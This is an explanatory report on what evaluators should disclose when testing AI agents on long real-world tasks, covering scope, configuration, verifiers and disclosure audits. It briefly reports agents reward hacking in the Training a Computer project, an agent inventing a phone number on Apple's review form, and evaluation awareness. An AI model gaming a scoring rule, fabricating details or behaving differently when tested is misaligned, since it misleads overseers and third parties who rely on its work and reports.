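# What to Report When AI Systems Are Evaluated in Open-World Settings

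## What is an open-world evaluation, and why is a score not enough to report it?

An open-world evaluation tests an AI system on one or a few long, messy tasks in a real or near-real setting, and the evaluators judge the system largely by studying what it did. In a benchmark, which is the older and far more common method, evaluators compare many systems on a fixed set of tasks, usually with automatic scoring. Since early 2025, AI developers, universities, non-profits and individual engineers have run a growing number of open-world evaluations and reported them in very different ways.

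Two tasks show the difference. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, gives an AI system a bug report from a popular Python project. The system writes a fix, and a program runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked a system to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. This required code-signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms, and a review by Apple that the researchers could not control. The app was published, but a reader who knows only that does not know how often people had to help, what the attempt cost, how many attempts there were, or whether the system did anything along the way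 that it should not have done.

### The terms

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and instead organised their literature survey around five properties: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. For reporting, it is enough to define an agent loosely as an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

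The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. As Anthropic points out, testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together. The configuration is everything that determines which system evaluators tested: the model version, settings, scaffold, tools, prompts and safeguards.

A run is one complete attempt at the task by one configuration. The log, or transcript, records the agent's actions, tool outputs, messages and any visible reasoning during a run. An intervention is any human act that helps, corrects, restarts or stops the agent during the run. The verifier decides whether the run succeeded, and can be an automatic test, a second model acting as judge, an expert, or an outside institution such as Apple's review team. The agent's own claim of success is not enough. In Anthropic's example,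 a flight-booking agent may end by announcing a successful booking, but the verifier should check whether the database holds a reservation.

An evaluation's construct is the capability or property it is meant to measure. Evaluators cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from results they can observe. For example, they infer skill at software engineering from passing tests, or skill at getting through a bureaucratic process from an app going live. Construct validity, a term Tabassi and colleagues take from measurement science, is how well a measure captures the intended concept.

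"Open-world" has an older meaning in image recognition, where it describes classifiers that may receive inputs from classes they never learned. A good open-world classifier trained only on cats and dogs flags a photograph of a horse as unknown instead of labeling it a cat or a dog. The term there refers to an open set of classes, whereas in an evaluation of an agent it refers to an open setting, with live services, strangers and rules that the evaluators did not write.

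### The definition and its edges

Kapoor and colleagues define open-world evaluations as "long-horizon, messy, real-world tasks assessed through small-sample qualitative analysis". To decide whether a given test belongs to the class, they look at five dimensions:

- Openness: does the agent work among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the outside world)?
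- Length: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another?
- Number of tasks: is there a single task, or a set small enough for close inspection?
- Human intervention: may people step in, beyond setting up the environment, when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the capability under test?
- Method of evaluation: do the evaluators rely mainly on close analysis of the logs, or on one average figure over many runs?

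No single answer decides the matter, and the authors go by the overall pattern.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also place open-world evaluations last in a range of five levels. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of the paper, gives examples for each. The first and simplest level is question sets such as MMLU and GPQA, which check knowledge cheaply, often by multiple choice, although people rarely use a model that way. The second is open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench, and the third is agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench. At the fourth level, evaluators run an agent benchmark and also study the logs, as the evaluation organisation METR does in its work on how long a task agents can complete. Further along the range, evaluations take more labour and evaluators learn more from each run.

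The levels overlap. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for grading by human experts, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. Most people see its results through GDPval-AA, which uses the same tasks but has a language model do the grading, making it much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

Length alone does not make a test open-world either. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, with delayed feedback and hidden customer preferences. The score is the cash left at the end, so by the five dimensions CEO-Bench looks like a benchmark with an unusually long task. Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which an Anthropic model played a video game, also ran in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues count it as open-world because it was one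 long task that people assessed by watching the agent.

When Anthropic used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, its main aim was to get the holes fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count a deployment like this as an open-world evaluation only if someone has documented the agent's role systematically and in public. So disclosure is part of the definition, at least in borderline cases.

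### How benchmarks mislead in both directions

A task specified precisely enough to be scored automatically can also be used for training. Developers now improve models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and Kapoor and colleagues note that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor double as training platforms. A model may therefore have practised on tasks very like those in the test, even if the test items stayed secret. Sometimes the items themselves leak into training data, word for word or in close paraphrase. Tabassi and colleagues add that when competition makes a benchmark score a target, developers can raise it without making the system more useful. Automatic scoring can also overlook what matters in the work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a METR analysis in which project maintainers would have rejected many SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests.

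Scores can also be too low. An agent that could do the job may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, hits a rate limit or gets stuck on a button that doesn't work properly. Sometimes the verifier is too narrow to recognize a good solution. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking benchmark task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the task's designers had foreseen. The benchmark counted this solution as a failure.

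Benchmark designers also keep to tasks that are cheap to repeat, because an average requires repeated runs. Building a C compiler with Anthropic's agents cost about $20,000, and no one will pay that hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to make upper-bound claims, which describe what a system can do under favourable conditions rather than how often it does it. They want these claims to serve as early warning, since something that works today with a large budget and some human help may soon be widespread, and institutions need time to prepare. For that purpose, it makes sense to let a person solve the CAPTCHA and see how far the agent gets.

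Evaluators could also build better benchmarks, and the authors acknowledge a real trade-off between that and open-world evaluation, but fixing a benchmark is slow. A flaw often shows only when a stronger model exploits it. A corrected version can take months, and someone then has to rerun the older models to keep results comparable over time. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, a later piece by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues from the same Princeton group, calls for more rigorous benchmarks, open-world evaluations and data on real-world use side by side. That seems sensible, because the case against benchmarks doesn't show that one long run is better evidence on every question, and on some questions it is plainly worse.

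### What open-world tests give up

Evaluators can rarely repeat an open-world run exactly, and two groups that try to run the same test may get results that can't be compared. The statistician David Donoho called benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning because they gave everyone a shared target, which open-world evaluations mostly lack. Evaluators also can't rank agents reliably from one or a few runs each, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents.

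Success is harder to define in open-world evaluations because open-ended tasks usually have no simple pass mark. Someone with expertise has to judge the product, and whenever a person intervenes, it may be unclear how much of the result to credit to the agent. The environment also changes. An agent with internet access may solve a hard programming problem through competence or because it found the solution online, and the growing stock of online solutions makes comparisons between years unreliable. Log analysis helps with some of these problems, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). No review of them is certain to catch everything.

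These losses make disclosure necessary. Readers can look up much of what a benchmark score leaves out. Someone who reads that a model solved 80% of SWE-bench Verified still needs to know the configuration, but can look up the tasks and tests and run them again. After an open-world run, there is much less to look up. The task took place once, in a setting that has since changed, and the evaluators may have decided along the way what counted as help and what counted as success. If they leave a fact out of their report, outsiders may have no way to recover it.

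Disclosure does not make a run repeatable. Publishing logs lets outsiders check the evaluators' analysis and add their own, but Kapoor and colleagues concede that the run stays as hard to reproduce as before. Tabassi and colleagues want evaluation methods for agents to be standardised, transparent and reproducible. Of these, open-world evaluators can promise only transparency, which is a reason to require it of them.

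### Ten evaluations and what their authors left out

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. They call the survey incomplete.

| Evaluation | Task for the agent or agents | Length | Human role | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Play Pokémon Red | Weeks | Setup only | Not disclosed |
| AI Village | Pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity | Months | Setup only | About $50,000 a year |
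| Project Vend | Run a small shop | Weeks | Monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Cursor browser | Write a web browser | 1 week | Setup only | $10,000–50,000 |
| C compiler | Write a compiler | 2 weeks | Monitoring | About $20,000 |
| Epoch knowledge work | Do three tasks from a researcher's job | Hours | Setup only | $20–200 a month |
| Codex design tool | Write a design program | About 25 hours | Setup only | About $200 |
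| vinext | Rebuild the web framework Next.js | About 1 week | Collaborative | About $1,100 |
| Training a Computer | Train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer | Hours to days | Mixed | $20–200 a month |
| Nanochat autoresearch | Speed up the training of a small language model | Days | Collaborative | Under $100 |

Readers cannot compare the figures in the cost column because two projects disclosed no costs and the others mix monthly and yearly rates with totals for a single project. The human role is also hard to determine, even for specialists classifying these projects. The paper lists it as "setup only" for the Pokémon run but elsewhere counts human intervention among the features that make that run an open-world evaluation.

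They found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clearly defined construct, documented interventions, public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability. Readers must take this partly on trust, since the survey table has no column for the construct or for public logs. The authors also have an interest in the finding, because they present CRUX, their own project for running such evaluations regularly, as the remedy. But their criticism is not limited to other people's work, since they include Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who led Training a Computer, and Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest, which runs AI Village.

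Training a Computer shows how much one disclosed detail can matter. When the agents worked alone, both failed and turned to reward hacking, satisfying the scoring rule without doing the intended task. With a human guiding it, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and the trained network handled multi-step computations it had not seen in training. If the researchers had published only the guided result, a reader could easily have credited the agent with the whole achievement.

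The Cloudflare engineer who ran the vinext project reported covering 94% of the Next.js interface for about $1,100. Other programmers later found security limitations and pointed out that much of the result depended on existing software and test suites built by people. The 94% figure may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence about software projects that start without such tests.

### What a report has to settle

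An evaluation report describes what the evaluators tested in one evaluation, how they tested it, what they found and what the limits were. For an open-world test, the report has to settle five matters, including scope, verifiers and constraints. Scope covers the construct, the configuration and the claim that a successful run would support. The report has to name the verifiers and their standards because approval by an app store doesn't show the same thing as approval by an experienced engineer. Constraints are the limits on time, money, tools and human help. They also include what the agent knew about the test, since a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, which is known as evaluation awareness.

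The uncertainty of a result depends on how many runs there were, including failed ones, and on whether the evaluators claim that the agent can do the task or that it usually does. The report should also include failures that happened during successful runs. In the App Store experiment, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Apple approved the app, and the researchers learned that the number was fake only when they went through the logs.

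## What should a report say about its claim and the system tested?

A statement of scope covers the claim, including the construct being measured, and the configuration of the system tested. Two software projects from early 2026 show how a vague claim lets readers draw opposite conclusions. A benchmark result from September 2026 shows how much a score can change when the same model is run with a different scaffold.

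### A compiler and a browser

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written the $20,000 compiler for the C language. Their 100,000-line compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

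A month earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had set hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to write a web browser. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agents worked for a week without interruption and wrote over a million lines of code, including their own rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. The browser could show simple websites but was far from ready for everyday use.

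Both projects published their code, and people who tried it filed complaints on GitHub. As published, the compiler failed on "hello world", the tiny program beginners use to test a new language. When users built the browser with the standard script, its welcome page hung.

By then the compiler had a reputation at odds with those complaints. The headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* continues "With Zero Human Input". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim only with its last word. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was "generally impressed".

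Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply because neither project clearly specified what it was measuring. Both results are very impressive if the aim was to measure how well agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less so if it was to measure whether they can produce software that people can use. Many complaints concerned qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance, which are hard to specify and may be sacrificed by an agent to get a program finished.

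The criticism is only partly fair to Carlini. He states his aim, which is to find out what language models can "just barely achieve" today so as to prepare for what they will do reliably later. He also says that the compiler can't yet replace a real one, and he lists its faults. It relies on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for his demonstration video. Even with all its optimisations switched on, it produces slower code than GCC does with all of them switched off.

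But the statement of aim comes well into the post. Carlini opens by calling the project a stress test of "agent teams", his method for running many agents in parallel, and says he will focus on what he learned about designing scaffolds. A reader could reasonably take the construct to be the method, the model's limits or the quality of the compiler. A list of faults doesn't show which one is meant, because how serious a fault is depends on what is being tested. Slow output is a serious failure in a test of usable software but hardly matters in a test of sustained work.

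### Stating the claim

A report should name the construct being tested near the top, in words specific enough to exclude similar ones. Kapoor and colleagues did this in their App Store experiment. They wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, and said they were not primarily interested in its programming ability. That explains why they asked for a very simple app, which would look like a way to make the test easy if the construct were software engineering.

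Readers also need to know how the evaluators chose the task. Carlini had given the same compiler project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. He therefore knew that the task was close to the limit of what the models could do, which suits his aim. A C compiler is also an unusually favourable project for agents because good test suites and a trusted compiler to check against already exist. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and left the remaining files to the new compiler, so that each agent could find different bugs. Few software projects start with a finished version of the product to compare against, so his result, like the vinext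 project's, is weaker evidence about software that starts without such help.

Finally, the report should state what success and failure would each show, preferably in words the evaluators wrote before the run. One success is enough to show that a system can do something under the stated conditions. Failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the model, the scaffold, the prompt or a broken web page. In Carlini's account, Opus 4.6 could not write the part needed to start Linux on PC processors within the kernel's limit of 32 kilobytes. Its attempts came out at over 60 kilobytes, and Carlini says he tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults without full success. This failure is fair evidence of a limit of Opus 4.6 in that scaffold, but it doesn't show that AI agents in general can't do the task.

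Success in the main task can also leave part of the construct untested. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the breathing-exercise app, so the evaluation did not show how the agent would have handled them. Without that remark, many readers would assume that the agent had responded to objections to get the app through review.

### Stating the configuration

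The second half of a scope statement identifies the system closely enough for someone else to assemble it again. It should give:

- the exact model version, in the form the provider uses
- the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts
- the scaffold and its version, with any changes the evaluators made
- the tools, accounts and permissions available to the agent
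- the full prompts
- which safeguards were on
- the dates of the run

The report should state which safeguards were on because they can make a model refuse a task it is able to do. A failure with safeguards on may reflect the developer's policy, and ordinary customers may be unable to reproduce a success that was achieved with them off. The system card is usually the place to state whether customers get the tested model at all. Dates matter more here than in a benchmark because the setting changes as well as the model. Apple, for example, can revise its review rules at any time.

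Small changes to a system's setup are easy to miss in a report. Kapoor and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with adaptive thinking switched on and broad control over a virtual Mac. They say in the main text that they kept OpenClaw's default setup except for the prompt and the agent's access to the machine. But they mention in a footnote that a second agent checked the first one's output and woke it every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the main text alone would end up with a different system.

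### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, not an open-world evaluation, but it is useful here because ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and published both sets of results. Open-world evaluators can rarely afford this comparison. The tasks are turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two headline scores for the model, both published on the day it launched in September 2026: 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

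The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model must decide what to write in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

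The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra got its 62.7% at the highest setting ("max") and its 99.9% two steps lower, at "high". ARC Prize published the scores for every setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
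| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness is 36 points at max reasoning and 45 at high. The reasoning setting hardly affects GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter, but in the Standard harness the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%. Someone could truthfully report Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as either 17.5% or 99.9%. Because the adapter both preserves reasoning and compacts conversations, a reader can't tell from these figures which change raised the score more.

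ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The 62.7% is the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since all of them use the same minimal interface. The 99.9% indicates what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to an upper-bound claim. Neither figure supports a conclusion about messy real-world work, because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

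OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening text of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, without naming a harness there. Many outlets then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made this comparison without a caveat about the harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase.

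Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, so it had good reason to know how much the scaffold mattered. The result supports the argument that the Standard harness understates what such models do in practice. It is also a reason to print the name of the harness beside the score, as ARC Prize has committed to doing. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both conditions.

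### How much research papers disclose

Two audits in 2026 measured how often researchers report such details. Neither covered open-world evaluations, but both dealt with closely related work.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two published SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not decide which score to cite. The teams that reported the scores had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

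They then scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for single answers. For each of five fields, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Its overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the fields that apply.

| Field | What the paper should state | Agent papers (8) | Older papers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
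| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts, tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
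| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers fully disclosed its harness, mainly because none identified the software environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents. Most gave at best a label such as "latest", which the owner can later move to a different environment. A provider can also point a commercial model's name, such as "gpt-4o", to a new version without announcing it, so two papers that use the same name six months apart may have tested different models. The schema therefore asks for the date of the run.

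Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their audit a pilot. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and for two papers had to work from the abstract and the code repository's documentation. According to the text, all eight agent papers scored 0.5 on benchmark identity, but in the table one of them, AgentBench, has a 1.0, and the averages match the table.

The gap between the two groups also deserves some caution. The audit suggests that the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, lowers their average, but its own table shows that the average would fall to 0.36 without that field. The audit also appears to score cost unevenly. MBPP, one of the older papers, got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench got nothing although it reported training compute too. None of the agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the agents, and that finding does not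 depend on the comparison between groups. The audit measures only disclosure, so a paper with a low score may still describe careful work.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conducted a far larger study, *Frontier Lag*. They started with 112,303 papers listed in the research catalogue OpenAlex, dated mostly between January 2022 and April 2026, and selected 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text where it was available (4,766 papers). They checked the model's work against a sample they had coded by hand.

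Of the full texts, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Only 5.6% of papers on models able to use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. When a doctor reads that AI fails at some diagnosis, the study may have tested only one cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

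The headline result of *Frontier Lag* is that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers gave no test date, so the researchers assumed that those tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature remains uncertain, in large part because of the missing dates.

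The disclosure figures don't depend on that assumption and are more reliable, but they also have limits. Full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, which were not a random sample. The researchers estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. They also stress that a paper on an old model may be correct about that model, and they did not rerun any tests to see whether a newer one would change the result.

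As a remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of thirteen items in four blocks:

- Identification: exact model version, provider and means of access, and dates of the test.
- Context: the model's place in its family and why the authors chose it, the kind of capability claimed, and what they compared it with.
- Configuration: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, and prompting.
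- Evaluation: sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

Under one proposal, journals would reject papers that omit the model version, the kind of capability claimed or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. The separate specification for the checklist instead bases rejection on a missing model version or date, and its authors acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date can't be optional for an open-world evaluation, so a sensible minimum would combine both lists.

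Even then, evaluators would have to add to it, because neither VERSIO-AI nor the five-field schema has a separate item for the construct, safeguards or human help. Some of their items also have no open-world equivalent. For example, evaluators can't compute a digest of Apple's review team, so they can only describe the setting and give the date.

### The same result, stated twice

Suppose that an agent applies to a city office for permission to hold a street party and gets the permit. The case and all its details are invented. A weak scope statement might run:

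> An advanced AI agent obtained a street-party permit from a city government, which shows that AI can now handle bureaucracy.

A reader learns neither which system did this nor what "handle bureaucracy" includes. A strong statement of the same result takes more room:

> The evaluators wanted to know whether an agent can find out a public office's rules and complete an application under them. They did not test legal reasoning or negotiation. They considered three kinds of permit and, before any run, chose the street party permit because the whole process is online and a mistake would harm nobody. The agent used Model M, version 2026-05-04, at its "high" reasoning setting, in an unmodified version 2.3 of Scaffold S, with a web browser, an email account and the provider's normal safeguards on. The run lasted from 11 to 29 May 2026, and the appendix contains every prompt. The permit shows that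 this configuration could complete this application once, but not how often it would succeed or how it would do in another city. The office raised no objections, so the evaluators did not learn how the agent would answer one. They had decided beforehand to count a rejected application as a failure of the configuration, and to call the test inconclusive if an identity check stopped the agent before it could apply.

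## How should a report show who or what judged success?

In the invented street-party case, the city office judged the agent's success by granting the permit. Other evaluators might have had a lawyer or a second model assess the application. Any of these verifiers can accept bad work or reject good work. Readers need to know who or what gave the verdict, and how often it makes each mistake, to judge how much a success means.

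### The arithmetic of verifier error

Suppose that an agent truly succeeds in 30% of its runs. The verifier accepts 95% of good work, but it also accepts 20% of bad work. If p is the true success rate, then:

> observed success = p × (rate of accepting good work) + (1 − p) × (rate of accepting bad work)
>
> = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.285 + 0.140 = 0.425

The reported success rate is 42.5%, even though the verifier sounds fairly accurate. Most runs fail, so the failures it wrongly accepts raise the score more than the successes it wrongly rejects lower it. About a third of the accepted runs (0.140 out of 0.425) are bad. This matters in an open-world evaluation, where a reader may have only one accepted run to go by.

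The same verifier can also understate success, giving an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time a score of only 87.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge raises low scores and lowers high ones. In this example, the switch happens at a true success rate of 80%. The verifier also makes progress look smaller than it is, since a true rise from 30% to 90% appears as a rise from 42.5% to 87.5%.

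If evaluators know both error rates, they can turn the formula round and recover p:

> p = (observed success − rate of accepting bad work) ÷ (rate of accepting good work − rate of accepting bad work)
>
> = (0.425 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which epidemiologists already used for imperfect medical tests. To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample of the work and compare their labels with the verifier's. In one of the paper's examples, narrowing the range for p to ten percentage points takes about 200 hand-labelled items, even with unlimited test data.

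The correction is unreliable when the verifier accepts good and bad work at nearly the same rate. If it accepts 60% of good work and 50% of bad work, the denominator is only 0.10, so an error of three percentage points in the observed rate moves the estimate of p by thirty percentage points.

A judge's error rates on one model's work also can't safely be applied to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model judge two others on biology questions. The gap between the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler used shared error rates to correct such a comparison, the correction produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting this gap separately for each model compared.

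*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is an example of adequate disclosure. The researchers used a model to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. They report that it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a hand-labelled sample. The sample contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, and they call it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates hold for such pairs.

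Most open-world evaluations have too few runs for this correction. One run gives no rate to correct, and with a handful of runs the formula can give impossible values. If the verifier in the first example accepts one run out of ten, the corrected success rate is −13%. For such small samples, it is better to check every verdict by hand and use the formula only as a reminder of whether the verifier's errors raise or lower the measured success rate.

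### Automated tests

An automated test is cheap and usually gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only what its writer thought of. The METR analysis that Kapoor and colleagues cite against SWE-bench measures how much this matters. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the organisation asked whether the people who maintain software projects would accept code that passes the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and to merge it is to accept it.)

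METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as failures. It did not tell them which patches came from an AI, but acknowledges that they may have guessed from the style.

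The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. In terms of the formula above, METR corrected for the maintainers' rejection of good work and assumed that they never accept bad work.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate in the automated tests, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.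 METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in the exact values, because few tasks in the benchmark are long.

Whether the tests were wrong depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Some patches left the original problem unsolved or broke other code, and a test that accepts those is wrong whatever the evaluation claims. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Accepting these is an error if the claim is that the model can do a programmer's job, but not if the claim is only that it can fix the bug.

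METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the models to pass.

Tests can also reject good work. METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one, though METR had not chosen these patches at random. In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests taken from a pull request may be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

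In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found more such errors in tests of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task. One, for example, had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. In the other seven the task was broken. One required the agent to read the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Because the sample contained only failures, the audit doesn't show how many recorded successes were false.

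When an automated verifier judges success, the report should state what the tests check and what they leave out, who wrote them and when, and whether the agent could see them. It should also state how many passes and how many failures a person checked. If evaluators check only the failures, they will find errors that lowered the score but miss those that raised it.

### A model as judge

Evaluators use language models to grade work that is too open-ended for a fixed test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. It mostly uses ordinary code to check the final state of the files and websites. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The developers tested each judging prompt on labelled examples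 of right and wrong results before accepting it.

The paper discloses that the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its verdicts account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for a task. From these figures, a reader can estimate that a bad judge could move the average partial score by about eleven or twelve points at most. The effect on the number of fully completed tasks could be larger, since one wrong verdict on a checklist item is enough to make a completed task count as incomplete.

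Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models under test and played the simulated user who answers the agents' questions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the same benchmark with a different model, qwen3.7-plus, as agent, judge and simulated user. A model may overlook errors in an agent's work that it would make itself, though neither arrangement proves favouritism. Anyone who compares scores from the two papers is also comparing results from different judges.

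Agreement between judges is worth reporting because it can be surprisingly low. Dong and colleagues had two models from different companies label all 150 failures, and the models disagreed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then labelled all 74, and 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. This is a good design, but the researchers did not record the exact version of Claude Sonnet they used, so nobody can repeat that part of the labelling exactly.

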